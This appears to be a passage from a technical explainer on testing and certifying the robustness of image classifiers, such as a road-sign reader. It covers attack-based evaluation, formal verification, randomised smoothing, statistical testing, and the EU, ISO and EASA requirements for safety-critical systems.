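A successful attack is therefore evidence of a risk from noise only if errors remain common when the alterations are spread out around it. Even 17.8 per cent probably overstates that risk, because the alterations are still biased in a harmful direction. By contrast, a certificate that no alteration in a set causes an error also rules out errors from random alterations in that set.

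Rossolini also found that when the alterations were close to pure noise, the photographs most at risk were mainly those the network already classified with low confidence. The carmaker could therefore have the car rely more on its map when the classifier's confidence is low. This would help less against an attacker, because attacks also work on images that networks classify with high confidence.

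### Guarantees over all inputs

Mu and Lim object that thresholds make probabilistic robustness hard to interpret. A statement such as "95 per cent of signs have an error probability below 1 per cent" contains one probability inside another, and results at different tolerances are hard to compare. They instead propose a single number, tower robustness, defined as the probability that the network is correct when both the input and its alteration are random. This equals one minus an error measure that Wang and colleagues had already proposed, if both measures use the same distribution of alterations.

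Mu and Lim's main addition is a pair of bounds. They test each input statistically to see whether its error probability is at most ρ, with a chance of at most a of reaching the wrong conclusion. If a share s of inputs pass, tower robustness lies between

(1 − ρ)(s − a)/(1 + a) and 1 − ρ + ρs/(1 − a).

With s = 0.95, ρ = 0.01 and a = 0.001, the bounds are 93.9 and 99.95 per cent. The lower bound is conservative because it treats the network as always wrong on inputs that fail the test, even if it usually gets them right. The guarantee is global in that it covers the whole distribution of inputs, although s comes from a finite sample.

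A single robustness figure for all inputs can hide a dangerous concentration of errors. A tower robustness of 99 per cent could mean that the network misreads each sign 1 per cent of the time, or that it always misreads one sign in a hundred. Comparing several frames might correct the occasional errors but not the consistent ones, so the carmaker needs a threshold for individual signs as well as an average.

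### Attackers and accidents

None of these probabilities limits an attacker, because an attacker searches for errors, as in the mud example. Someone with a copy of the network can follow the gradient and may find a one-in-a-million error within 20 steps. As with the random bit strings, making errors far rarer only modestly increases how much the attacker must change the input.

The forum post *adversarial attacks and optimal control* connects this to control theory, claiming that when the risk of random failure falls exponentially, attacks become only linearly harder. Its opening example is Zillow, a property company whose automatic price estimates looked good on average but failed badly in use. The post quotes a diagnosis that Zillow mistook an adversarial environment for a random one.

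Many hazards have no attacker, though. Wang and colleagues give the example of imperfect sensors in self-driving cars, where some risk is usually acceptable and ruling out every harmful input is neither feasible nor necessary. For such hazards, a worst-case requirement can lead engineers to give up accuracy on common inputs to prevent errors that will almost never happen. It also treats an image with one possible harmful alteration the same as an image with a million. Wang and colleagues present their measure as a complement to worst-case measures.

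An estimate of probabilistic robustness is only as reliable as the noise distribution it assumes. In PRBench, at a radius of 0.12, the ordinary network withstood 47.07 per cent of uniform noise but only 29.79 per cent of Laplace noise. The adversarially trained network was less sensitive to the choice of distribution, falling from 94.85 to 91.29 per cent. These distributions alter pixels independently, as some sensor noise does, whereas fog changes neighbouring pixels together. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of the risk for cases where the distribution is unknown. The size of the noise also matters, and *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) introduces "robustness curves" for comparing robustness within and between datasets.

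### Choosing by hazard

The choice of measure should depend on whether the alteration is deliberate or arises by chance. If a person can choose it to cause an error, the requirement should be worst-case. If it arises by chance and the carmaker can estimate how often each condition occurs, the requirement should limit the probability of error. If nobody knows those frequencies, the carmaker should use a conservative distribution that gives extra weight to difficult conditions. A tail measure is worth adding where some errors are much more serious than others.

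Some hazards combine choice and chance. A vandal chooses a sticker s, but not the framing and weather t in which the camera sees it. If x(s, t) is the resulting crop, the right measure is

the maximum over s of P[f(x(s, t)) ≠ y], with t drawn at random.

Searching for the worst sticker and the worst framing together would be too strict, because it would count a sticker that works from only one improbable angle, while averaging over random stickers would be too lenient. The tolerated failure rate should still be low, because a single misreading is enough to give the wrong limit to a car that stores any speed limit it reads.

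This leads to three requirements for the sign classifier. The percentages are illustrative, and the final values depend on how much failure the whole car can tolerate.

| Hazard | What selects the alteration | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise, framing, fog, snow and fading | Chance | The network reads 99.5 per cent of signs correctly in at least 99 per cent of conditions sampled from recorded drives |
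| Stickers | A vandal chooses the sticker, and chance the framing and weather | For 80 per cent of signs, no permitted sticker causes errors in more than 1 per cent of conditions |
| Small pixel changes | Nobody on the road | Robust accuracy is at least 85 per cent, as a screening test |

A single harmful alteration now fails a crop only if it is one of the small pixel changes. For stop signs, the carmaker could lower the tolerance in the first requirement from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, because missing one is so dangerous.

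The PRBench results suggest that a supplier could easily meet the requirement for chance hazards but fail the one for stickers. The supplier will probably need to train on both sampled weather and worst-case stickers, so it should know both limits before training begins.

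## Showing that a network meets its requirement

The sign classifier now has separate limits for weather, stickers and small pixel changes, and the supplier has to show that its network meets each of them. The supplier can attack the network and report how often the attacks fail, prove that no permitted alteration causes an error, or run random trials and count the errors. These methods support different claims, and a supplier can easily overstate what its results show.

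### Attack testing

Testing a network with attacks gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where others failed. Weak attacks make this bound far too high. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many inflated results to two weaknesses in ordinary projected gradient descent, its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the true label a probability extremely close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient of this loss to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. In one CIFAR-10 network, nearly every gradient entry vanished for this reason. Dividing all the class scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack much more effective.

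Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of projected gradient descent that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far;
- the same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients.

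An image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds. The attacks need to differ because a network can resist one and fail against another. One CIFAR-10 network with 93.52 per cent clean accuracy had 89.48 per cent accuracy under the first attack and 0 per cent under the second.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Its fixed settings make suppliers' results comparable, but they aren't tailored to how a particular defence works. Testers can account for this with an adaptive attack, which they design for the network under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

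*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) presents a program that assembles a set of attacks from AutoAttack's components. The program automates the choice among known attacks, but it does not invent new ones for unfamiliar defences.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Suppose a supplier adds a step that rounds every pixel value to one of 32 levels before the crop reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel now usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Projected gradient descent, the usual way of finding adversarial examples, then fails even though the examples still exist.

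Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on effects of this kind. They broke six completely and one partially, with three techniques:

- For steps such as rounding, they ran the defence normally to compute the network's answer, but calculated the gradient as if the step did nothing. The approximation works because the rounded image is nearly the same as the original.
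- For defences that alter the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.
- For defences that pass the image through a long loop of computation, where gradients shrink to nothing or explode, they rewrote the problem in terms of different variables.

The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training, and one of them was the method of Mądry and colleagues.

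A reviewer can often spot hidden gradients in a supplier's own results. The first five signs in the table come from Athalye and colleagues, and the last follows from Croce and Hein's findings.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack | The many-step attack has probably got stuck |
| An attack without the network's parameters beats one that has them | Extra knowledge cannot weaken the best possible attack |
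| Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss | The gradient is not leading towards the errors |
| Larger permitted changes do not raise the success rate | The larger perturbation set includes the smaller one |
| Some crops survive when the attacker may change everything | The attacker could paste in a picture of another sign |
| Most gradient entries are exactly zero | The attack has nothing to follow |

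One network in Croce and Hein's tests showed the second sign. The three gradient-based attacks left its accuracy at 32 per cent or more, but Square Attack, which uses only the network's scores, cut it to 20.44 per cent. The fourth sign appeared in Kindermans and Staats's latent attacks, where accuracy rose when the attacker could make bigger changes. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a report with none of these signs may still be based on a weak attack.

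AutoAttack searches only norm balls, so the carmaker can use it for the small pixel changes but needs its own attack for stickers. For each sticker position, the tester can average the gradient over sampled framing and weather to find the most harmful pattern. The tester should then measure the error rate on a fresh sample of conditions, because a sticker will fool the network unusually often in the conditions used to design it.

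### Proving that no alteration works

A proof uses a calculation that covers every allowed alteration, instead of searching for a harmful one. Most image networks contain many ReLU units, which pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once we fix which units pass their values on, the rest of the network is usually linear, and its worst case over an L∞ ball is easy to find. An exact verifier works through the possible combinations of units that pass their values on and units that output zero.

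Many units stay on or stay off throughout the ball, so a verifier only has to split the others into two cases. If 30 units can switch, there are up to 2³⁰ patterns, or about a billion. Bigger networks and larger radii usually mean that more units can switch, so verification time can grow exponentially.

Bound propagation avoids most of this work by calculating a range for every value in the network, layer by layer. If the ranges show that the true class's score stays above every other score throughout the ball, the prediction is safe. But the ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two units both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but calculating with the two ranges separately allows anything from −1 to 1. Better methods use linear formulas to record how each value depends on the input. When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits a ReLU unit into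 its two cases and calculates tighter bounds for each. It keeps splitting units until it has a proof, finds an adversarial example or runs out of time.

The VNN-COMP competition compares programs that do this. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools on 3,373 cases in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck, which its team built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. The overall rate makes the tools look better than they are, since nearly a third of the cases come from one set of tiny text classifiers with only 30 inputs. The winner's results on individual benchmarks are more informative.

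| Benchmark | Inputs | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, with 138 million parameters | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera movement indoors | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

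The traffic-sign benchmark provides little evidence about what a robustly trained sign classifier could achieve. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases, which used L∞ changes of 1 to 15 levels. But in 36 of them no proof was possible, because α,β-CROWN found a counterexample. The networks were also unusual in that their designers had reduced most parameters to +1 or −1 to save computing power, and Ladner and colleagues mention no training for robustness. The benchmark also contained only nine photographs.

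Network size alone does not determine whether a proof is possible. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for VGG-16, the largest network in the table, although some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. The camera benchmark also covers only small changes, with movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of about 0.00025 degrees, whereas the carmaker's requirement allows a sign to rotate by 7 degrees.

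Proving robustness to stickers is even harder. A proof for one 16-by-16-pixel square must cover every combination of 768 values, and the square has 2,401 possible positions. At 1,000 seconds per position, the proof for a single crop could take 28 days.

### How much engineers can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation in the set changes the classification. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained to be both robust and easy to verify. For each network, α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows results for four of the networks as percentages of all test images.

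| Data and L∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

At 8/255, the certified accuracy of 35.49 per cent is less than half the leaderboard record under AutoAttack. Part of the gap arises because training a network so that its robustness can be proved lowers its clean accuracy to 57 per cent.

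At 2/255, the standard network's robust accuracy lies between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent, and the wide network's between 60.28 and 74.61. The standard network seems more robust, but the undecided images make this uncertain. Widening the network made it harder to verify, and its 1,433 undecided images alone took nearly 400 hours of computing time.

The most convincing results combine proofs with attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a handwritten-digit network whose robust accuracy had already been proved to be at least 93.32 per cent, and the attack reduced its accuracy to 93.96 per cent. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between these two figures, which are 0.64 percentage points apart.

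### When a proof is wrong

Verifiers can have bugs. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. One new tool gave 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

False proofs are difficult to catch because the organisers usually learn of one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, 77 more than the winner. Its score could reflect either an excellent method for transformers or a bug. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image with a known adversarial example, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. Two other benchmarks test for false proofs directly, one with hidden counterexamples and one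 with answers known in advance. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step, and different chips round differently. A proof for the supplier's 32-bit network may not hold for the 8-bit version in the car. The carmaker should ask for proofs about the version it will install, and at least rerun the attacks on the car's own chip.

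### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the vote over many noisy copies of an input, provides certificates without analysing the inside of the network. The noise on each value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, the vote cannot change within an L2 distance of

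R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is again the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The reason is easiest to see with a flat decision boundary. If 99 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the crop must be 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary. An attacker who moves the crop that far towards the boundary reduces the correct class's share to 50 per cent, and any smaller move leaves that class ahead. The theorem shows that a flat boundary is the worst case.

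The tester can't know p exactly, so has to estimate it. Suppose the tester uses a few noisy copies to identify the leading class, and then 688 new copies all receive that label. If p were below 0.99, this would happen less than once in a thousand tests, so the certificate holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. Certifying a larger radius takes more copies. The carmaker's L∞ changes of 4/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74. To cover them, the tester would have to show that p is about 0.99975, which takes around 27,000 copies of each crop.

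The method works for networks of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet photographs at an L2 radius of 0.5, and by 2022 Carlini and colleagues had reached 71 per cent. But these radii are small for a road sign. Turning a single pixel from black to white is an L2 change of 1.73, so a radius of 1.16 does not cover it. The noise is also strong enough to hide faint digits. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, so the car would have to classify hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of each crop while driving.

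### What certificates say about new signs

A certificate is an exact proof, but it covers only the alterations of one crop. Any conclusion about other signs is statistical, and the carmaker needs a random sample to draw it. If the supplier certifies 850 of 1,000 randomly chosen crops, the carmaker can be 95 per cent confident that the supplier could certify at least about 83 per cent of crops from the same source.

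The car could also compute a certificate for each new crop as it drives. This would prove that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct, because the car doesn't know the true label. The certificate would still show that if an attacker has altered the crop by less than the certified radius, the network would have given the unaltered crop the same answer.

### Counting errors in random trials

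For hazards that arise by chance, the supplier can sample conditions and count errors. If the network fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

If 30,000 trials produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the supplier would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

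A network has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. A network that fails once in 100,000 cases, ten times better than required, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. The carmaker should therefore decide beforehand how many failures to allow, and run enough trials for a good network to pass.

Under the earlier weather requirement, the network must read 99.5 per cent of signs correctly in at least 99 per cent of conditions. If it reads one sign correctly in 299 random conditions, that shows with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate on that sign is at most 1 per cent. To show that 99.5 per cent of signs meet this limit, 630 signs would all have to pass, allowing for signs above the limit that pass by chance. This would take about 188,000 crops. But a sign that the network misreads in only 0.1 per cent of conditions would fail about a quarter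 of the time. A workable test would use more conditions per sign and allow a few errors.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If 30,000 frames come from 1,000 signs, and the network tends to get either all or none of a sign's frames right, the evidence is closer to that from 1,000 trials and the bound is closer to 0.3 per cent. Reusing a test set also weakens the result, because a supplier that keeps adjusting its network until it passes has partly fitted the network to the test.

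The trials must also resemble actual use. Suppose the network misreads one sign in 1,000 on wet nights and none otherwise. If wet nights make up 1 per cent of the test, the network has a 74 per cent chance of passing 30,000 trials without a failure. If wet nights make up 20 per cent of driving in the region where the car goes on sale, the real failure rate is 2 in 10,000, twice the limit. Testing wet nights separately and weighting the results by how often wet nights occur in actual driving would fix this, but running more trials of the same kind would not.

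### A proposal for statistical certification

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes making such tests the basis of certification. A public authority would first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions. The developer would then test the system against them with two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, which need only the network's outputs.

RoMA randomly alters one input many times and each time records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong class. It checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they don't, and uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong class would pass a chosen confidence threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of correctly classified inputs in one category and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how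 far a sample average can differ from the true one.

Separating the choice of limit from the test is a good idea, because it prevents a supplier from choosing a limit that its network already meets. The calculation is less convincing for rare failures. Suppose that 10,000 alterations give wrong-class confidences with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Under a normal curve, the chance of exceeding 0.5 is about 6 in 10¹⁶. If none of the 10,000 exceeds 0.5, counting alone would support a bound of only 3 in 10,000. The much lower estimate depends on the curve being right eight standard deviations from the average, where there are no data, and a goodness-of-fit test mostly checks the middle of the distribution.

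Levy and Perl cite a comparison on small collision-avoidance networks in which RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of exact results and took under 16 minutes. That accuracy is useful for a limit of 5 per cent, but not for the limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour that they take from aviation for an emergency-braking example. They say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for that limit in advance. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ and 99 per cent confidence, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take 73,000 years at a million per second. The braking example contains no measurements, and it compares a limit per hour with a failure probability per image, although a camera may take 100,000 images in an hour.

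They acknowledge several of these difficulties, including that random sampling can miss a narrow region of dangerous errors and that the guarantee fails if the values are not normally distributed. In that case, they suggest narrowing the certified conditions until the values are normally distributed. This would not suit the carmaker, because the certified conditions have to be based on those found on the road. They also exclude deliberate attacks, so the method could apply to fog and sensor noise but not to stickers.

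### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 also covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview, and part 2, from 2023, deals with formal methods, meaning proofs. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of part 3, on statistical methods, for comment in December 2025.

The draft requires organisations to define the intended conditions of use, set and justify thresholds before the assessment, and test on data that represent those conditions. They must test disturbances separately and in meaningful combinations, such as fog with a tilted sign. After deployment, they must regularly collect new data and check them against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. The draft also recommends checking whether changing the hardware or numerical precision has affected robustness. It gives no numerical thresholds, which depend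 on the use.

Two of its provisions would be too weak for the sign classifier. One is a method that judges robustness by how much performance drops under altered conditions. A network whose accuracy falls from 80 to 79 per cent would score better than one whose accuracy falls from 98 to 95, and a network that always gives the same answer might show no drop at all. The carmaker should also set a minimum accuracy under the altered conditions.

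The two-sentence section on measuring adversarial robustness calls for testers to compute the error rate under a fixed maximum change to the input, and lists the fast gradient sign method among the suitable attacks. It does not require adaptive attacks or checks for hidden gradients, so a supplier could follow it and still greatly overstate its network's robustness.

### Which evidence supports which claim

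The carmaker's specification could add: "The supplier shall set pass marks before testing and shall name the network version, the attacks and their settings, and the source of the test crops. Independent testers may use any other attack within the permitted limits, and every error they confirm counts."

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The network fails on this crop | One adversarial example, confirmed on the car's chip | How common such failures are |
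| No permitted pixel change alters the answer for this crop | A completed proof from a sound verifier | Other crops, larger changes and stickers |
| At least 83 per cent of crops have such a proof | Proofs for 850 of 1,000 randomly chosen crops | Conditions missing from the sample |
| Chance errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases | 30,000 independent trials without a failure, in realistic conditions | Deliberate attacks and changed conditions |
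| Network A is more robust than network B | A proved figure for A above the attack result for B, on the same crops | Other perturbation sets |
| For 80 per cent of signs, no permitted sticker causes errors in more than 1 per cent of conditions | No practical proof; failed adaptive attacks give limited support | Attacks that nobody has tried |

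## Writing requirements for safety-critical systems

The carmaker still has to decide what the rest of the car must do when the classifier is wrong. It should also check whether the law or safety standards set stricter limits than its own.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which providers may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The systems must also resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses, with measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate".

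These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. Cars and aircraft have their own safety legislation, so Article 15 does not bind their makers directly. However, the Act requires the European Commission to take the article's requirements into account when writing future vehicle and aviation rules.

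A tester could not apply Article 15 as it stands, because it specifies no perturbation set, error rate or test method. It also requires providers to declare accuracy figures but not robustness figures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) finds legal shortcomings in these provisions and points out that machine-learning researchers study robustness to both adversarial and accidental causes. Article 15 covers errors and faults in one paragraph and adversarial examples in another, under cybersecurity. A supplier could therefore report good "robustness" after testing only an accidental cause such as fog.

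Some vagueness is unavoidable, because the same article covers software that sorts job applications and software that reads medical scans, and no single ε would suit both. The Act leaves the detail to benchmarks, which the Commission must encourage, and to technical standards. If the Commission formally cites a standard, regulators presume that products meeting it comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

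Two relevant standards are still drafts. The first, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. The *Robustness guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, calls it the future foundational standard for assessing both. But the scope published with ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), the Serbian version of the draft, includes only "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning general ones that apply across industries, so the standard is unlikely to specify a sticker size for the carmaker.

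The second draft, prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, was written by the joint European standards committee CEN/CLC/JTC 21 and went out for formal comment in May 2026. The committee states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. The draft has separate clauses on choosing relevant attacks, specifying what the attacker knows and setting acceptance criteria, which are much the same decisions that the carmaker has had to make.

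The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. It is debatable whether a sticker covering a sixteenth of a sign is small. However, the draft's definition of model evasion covers any attack that changes a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, regardless of the perturbation's size, so a provider could not safely ignore stickers.

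### Standards for aircraft and cars

Aviation has more detailed guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper lists objectives for companies seeking approval for a system that contains a trained model.

| Objective | What the company must examine | Suggested test cases |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Replaced or mislabelled training data, different random starting points |
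| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model | Sensor noise, across the whole operational design domain |
| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions | Snow, fog, inputs from outside the domain, "adversarial" cases |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Stability and robustness of the installed model | Sensor noise, snow, fog, inputs from outside the domain |

The company itself sets the acceptable levels of stability and robustness. The disturbances used to test stability should represent the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which the system is meant to work. EASA defines "adversarial" cases as those that do not follow from the requirements but may still disrupt the model's behaviour. It suggests using optimisation to imitate an attacker, then retraining on the inputs found. It considers formal methods promising but so far limited to local evaluations, which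 matches what certificates can prove.

The suggested tests for the installed model leave out the adversarial cases, although another objective requires the company to verify that converting the model has not harmed its properties.

EASA deals with the remaining uncertainty by limiting what a network may do. At first, it will reject applications whose machine-learning components include items at either of the two highest levels of criticality. It also bars companies from lowering the level of an item inside a machine-learning component, so a company cannot justify testing one network less strictly by adding a second to the same component.

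Binding rules are still in development. In November 2025, EASA responded to the AI Act with NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The plan for this rulemaking, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is based on Issue 02. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that a second proposal will connect the new framework to existing aviation rules (*Navigating the Runway*). EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August 2026 on a proposed Issue 03, which adds further AI techniques and more autonomous systems.

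Two industry bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, are also jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for developing and approving aircraft systems that contain AI. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as forthcoming, under its earlier number, AS6983.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a car's electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but not well enough. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a developer starts from vehicle-level hazards, derives safety requirements for the AI component, and then argues from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Vehicle cybersecurity has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434. A sticker designed to fool the AI component concerns both safety and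 security engineers, and either group could assume that the other is dealing with it.

The published texts call for an appropriate level of robustness, tests in adverse conditions or an acceptable remaining risk. None of them requires a network to have no adversarial examples, and they leave the numbers to the developer. The carmaker's requirement is therefore already more specific than any of them.

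### Safety with a fallible classifier

A misread sign causes harm only if the car acts on the misreading. The carmaker can therefore make the car safer without changing the network, by adding other sources of information and deciding what the car should do when sources conflict.

Redundancy means having a second way to get the answer. A second network gives weak protection against attacks because adversarial examples often fool several networks at once. Suppose two networks each misread 1 per cent of signs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01 per cent of signs. If half of the signs that fool the first also fool the second, both are wrong on 0.5 per cent, 50 times as many. A map of speed limits is a stronger backup because a sticker on a sign does not change it, and its errors have different causes, such as being out of date.

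The car also needs a rule for combining the two sources. A cautious rule lets either source slow the car but requires both to agree before the car speeds up. If the classifier reads a 40 sign as 45, the car stays at 40 unless the map also gives a limit of 45. However, one false reading can slow the car unnecessarily, and a sudden drop from 70 to 20 on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision. The car should therefore slow gradually when only one source gives the lower limit.

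Plausibility checks compare a reading with what usually occurs. A limit of 70 outside a school is implausible, and so is a limit that changes three times in a hundred metres. These checks catch gross errors with little effort, but they cannot distinguish a 40 from a 45 on a road where either limit would be normal.

A runtime monitor checks for signs that the network may be unreliable, such as dirt on the lens, dense fog or low confidence. Under EASA's objectives, systems should also indicate their confidence in an output. But monitors can raise many false alarms. Suppose the classifier misreads one sign in 1,000, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those errors but also rejects 1 per cent of correct readings. For every 1,000 signs, it will catch about one error and raise about ten false alarms. If each alarm interrupts the driver, the driver will soon ignore them.

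When a monitor or check rejects a reading, the car needs a fallback. It could use the lower of its current speed limit and the map's limit, and tell the driver. Handing the whole decision to the driver can be unsafe, because a driver who has relied on the car for an hour may not have noticed the last sign. EASA (2026) likewise warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. An attacker may also trigger the fallback on purpose, so it must be safe even when it happens often.

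Finally, the carmaker can restrict the operational design domain. If the classifier is poor in dense fog, the car can stop using it when visibility falls below 100 metres. This works only for conditions that the car can detect. Restricting the classifier to signs without adversarial stickers would be useless, because the car cannot detect when it has left that domain.

### Stored corrections for a complete table

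In one kind of system, engineers can remove the network's errors altogether. Christensen and colleagues studied aircraft collision avoidance, where a computer advises a pilot to turn, climb or descend. Engineers compute the correct advice for each situation in advance and store it in a table. The table for a planned system needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, too much for current aircraft computers, so researchers train neural networks to reproduce it in less space. The networks make some errors, and wrong advice could send one aircraft towards another.

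A Safety Net corrects them in four steps:

1. Train the networks on every entry in the table.
2. Run them on every entry and compare each answer with the table.
3. Store the correct answer wherever a network is wrong.
4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest entry, use the stored answer if there is one, and otherwise use the network's answer.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems. The horizontal system has about 2.2 million entries divided among 40 networks, which were right on 99.65 per cent of them, leaving roughly 7,500 corrections to store. The vertical system has about 36.5 million entries divided among nine networks, which were right on 97.77 per cent, leaving roughly 810,000 corrections. The complete systems took up about 5 and 230 megabytes respectively, and produced each answer in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while an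 aircraft needs one answer per second.

In effect, the design meets the strict criterion by checking every input. Every answer on the grid of entries is correct, so no entry can be an adversarial example. A worse network makes the list of corrections longer but does not weaken this guarantee.

Even here, the guarantee covers only agreement with the table, so it doesn't help if the table is wrong or a sensor reports a false position. It also holds only at the grid points. The horizontal system has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, about one every 9 degrees, and rounds everything in between. An earlier version of the method used formal verification to prove agreement over continuous regions between grid values, but for a smaller part of the problem. A full-scale system would have about 1.2 billion entries, compared with 53,792 for one of the 40 horizontal networks.

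The stability and robustness objectives of Issue 02 do not require fully correct outputs, although Christensen and colleagues write in their summary that EASA requires them. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe Safety Nets as exceeding EASA's requirements, which seems right to me.

The method does not extend to camera images, for three reasons. First, there are too many possible images. The number of possible sign crops has nearly 30,000 digits. Even if the carmaker shrank each crop to 8 by 8 pixels, each black or white, there would be 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them, and checking a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Second, nobody has a table of correct answers for images, and producing them is the classifier's purpose. Third, rounding a collision-avoidance state usually gives a similar situation, but the stored image nearest to a 40 sign in fog may show a 45 sign.

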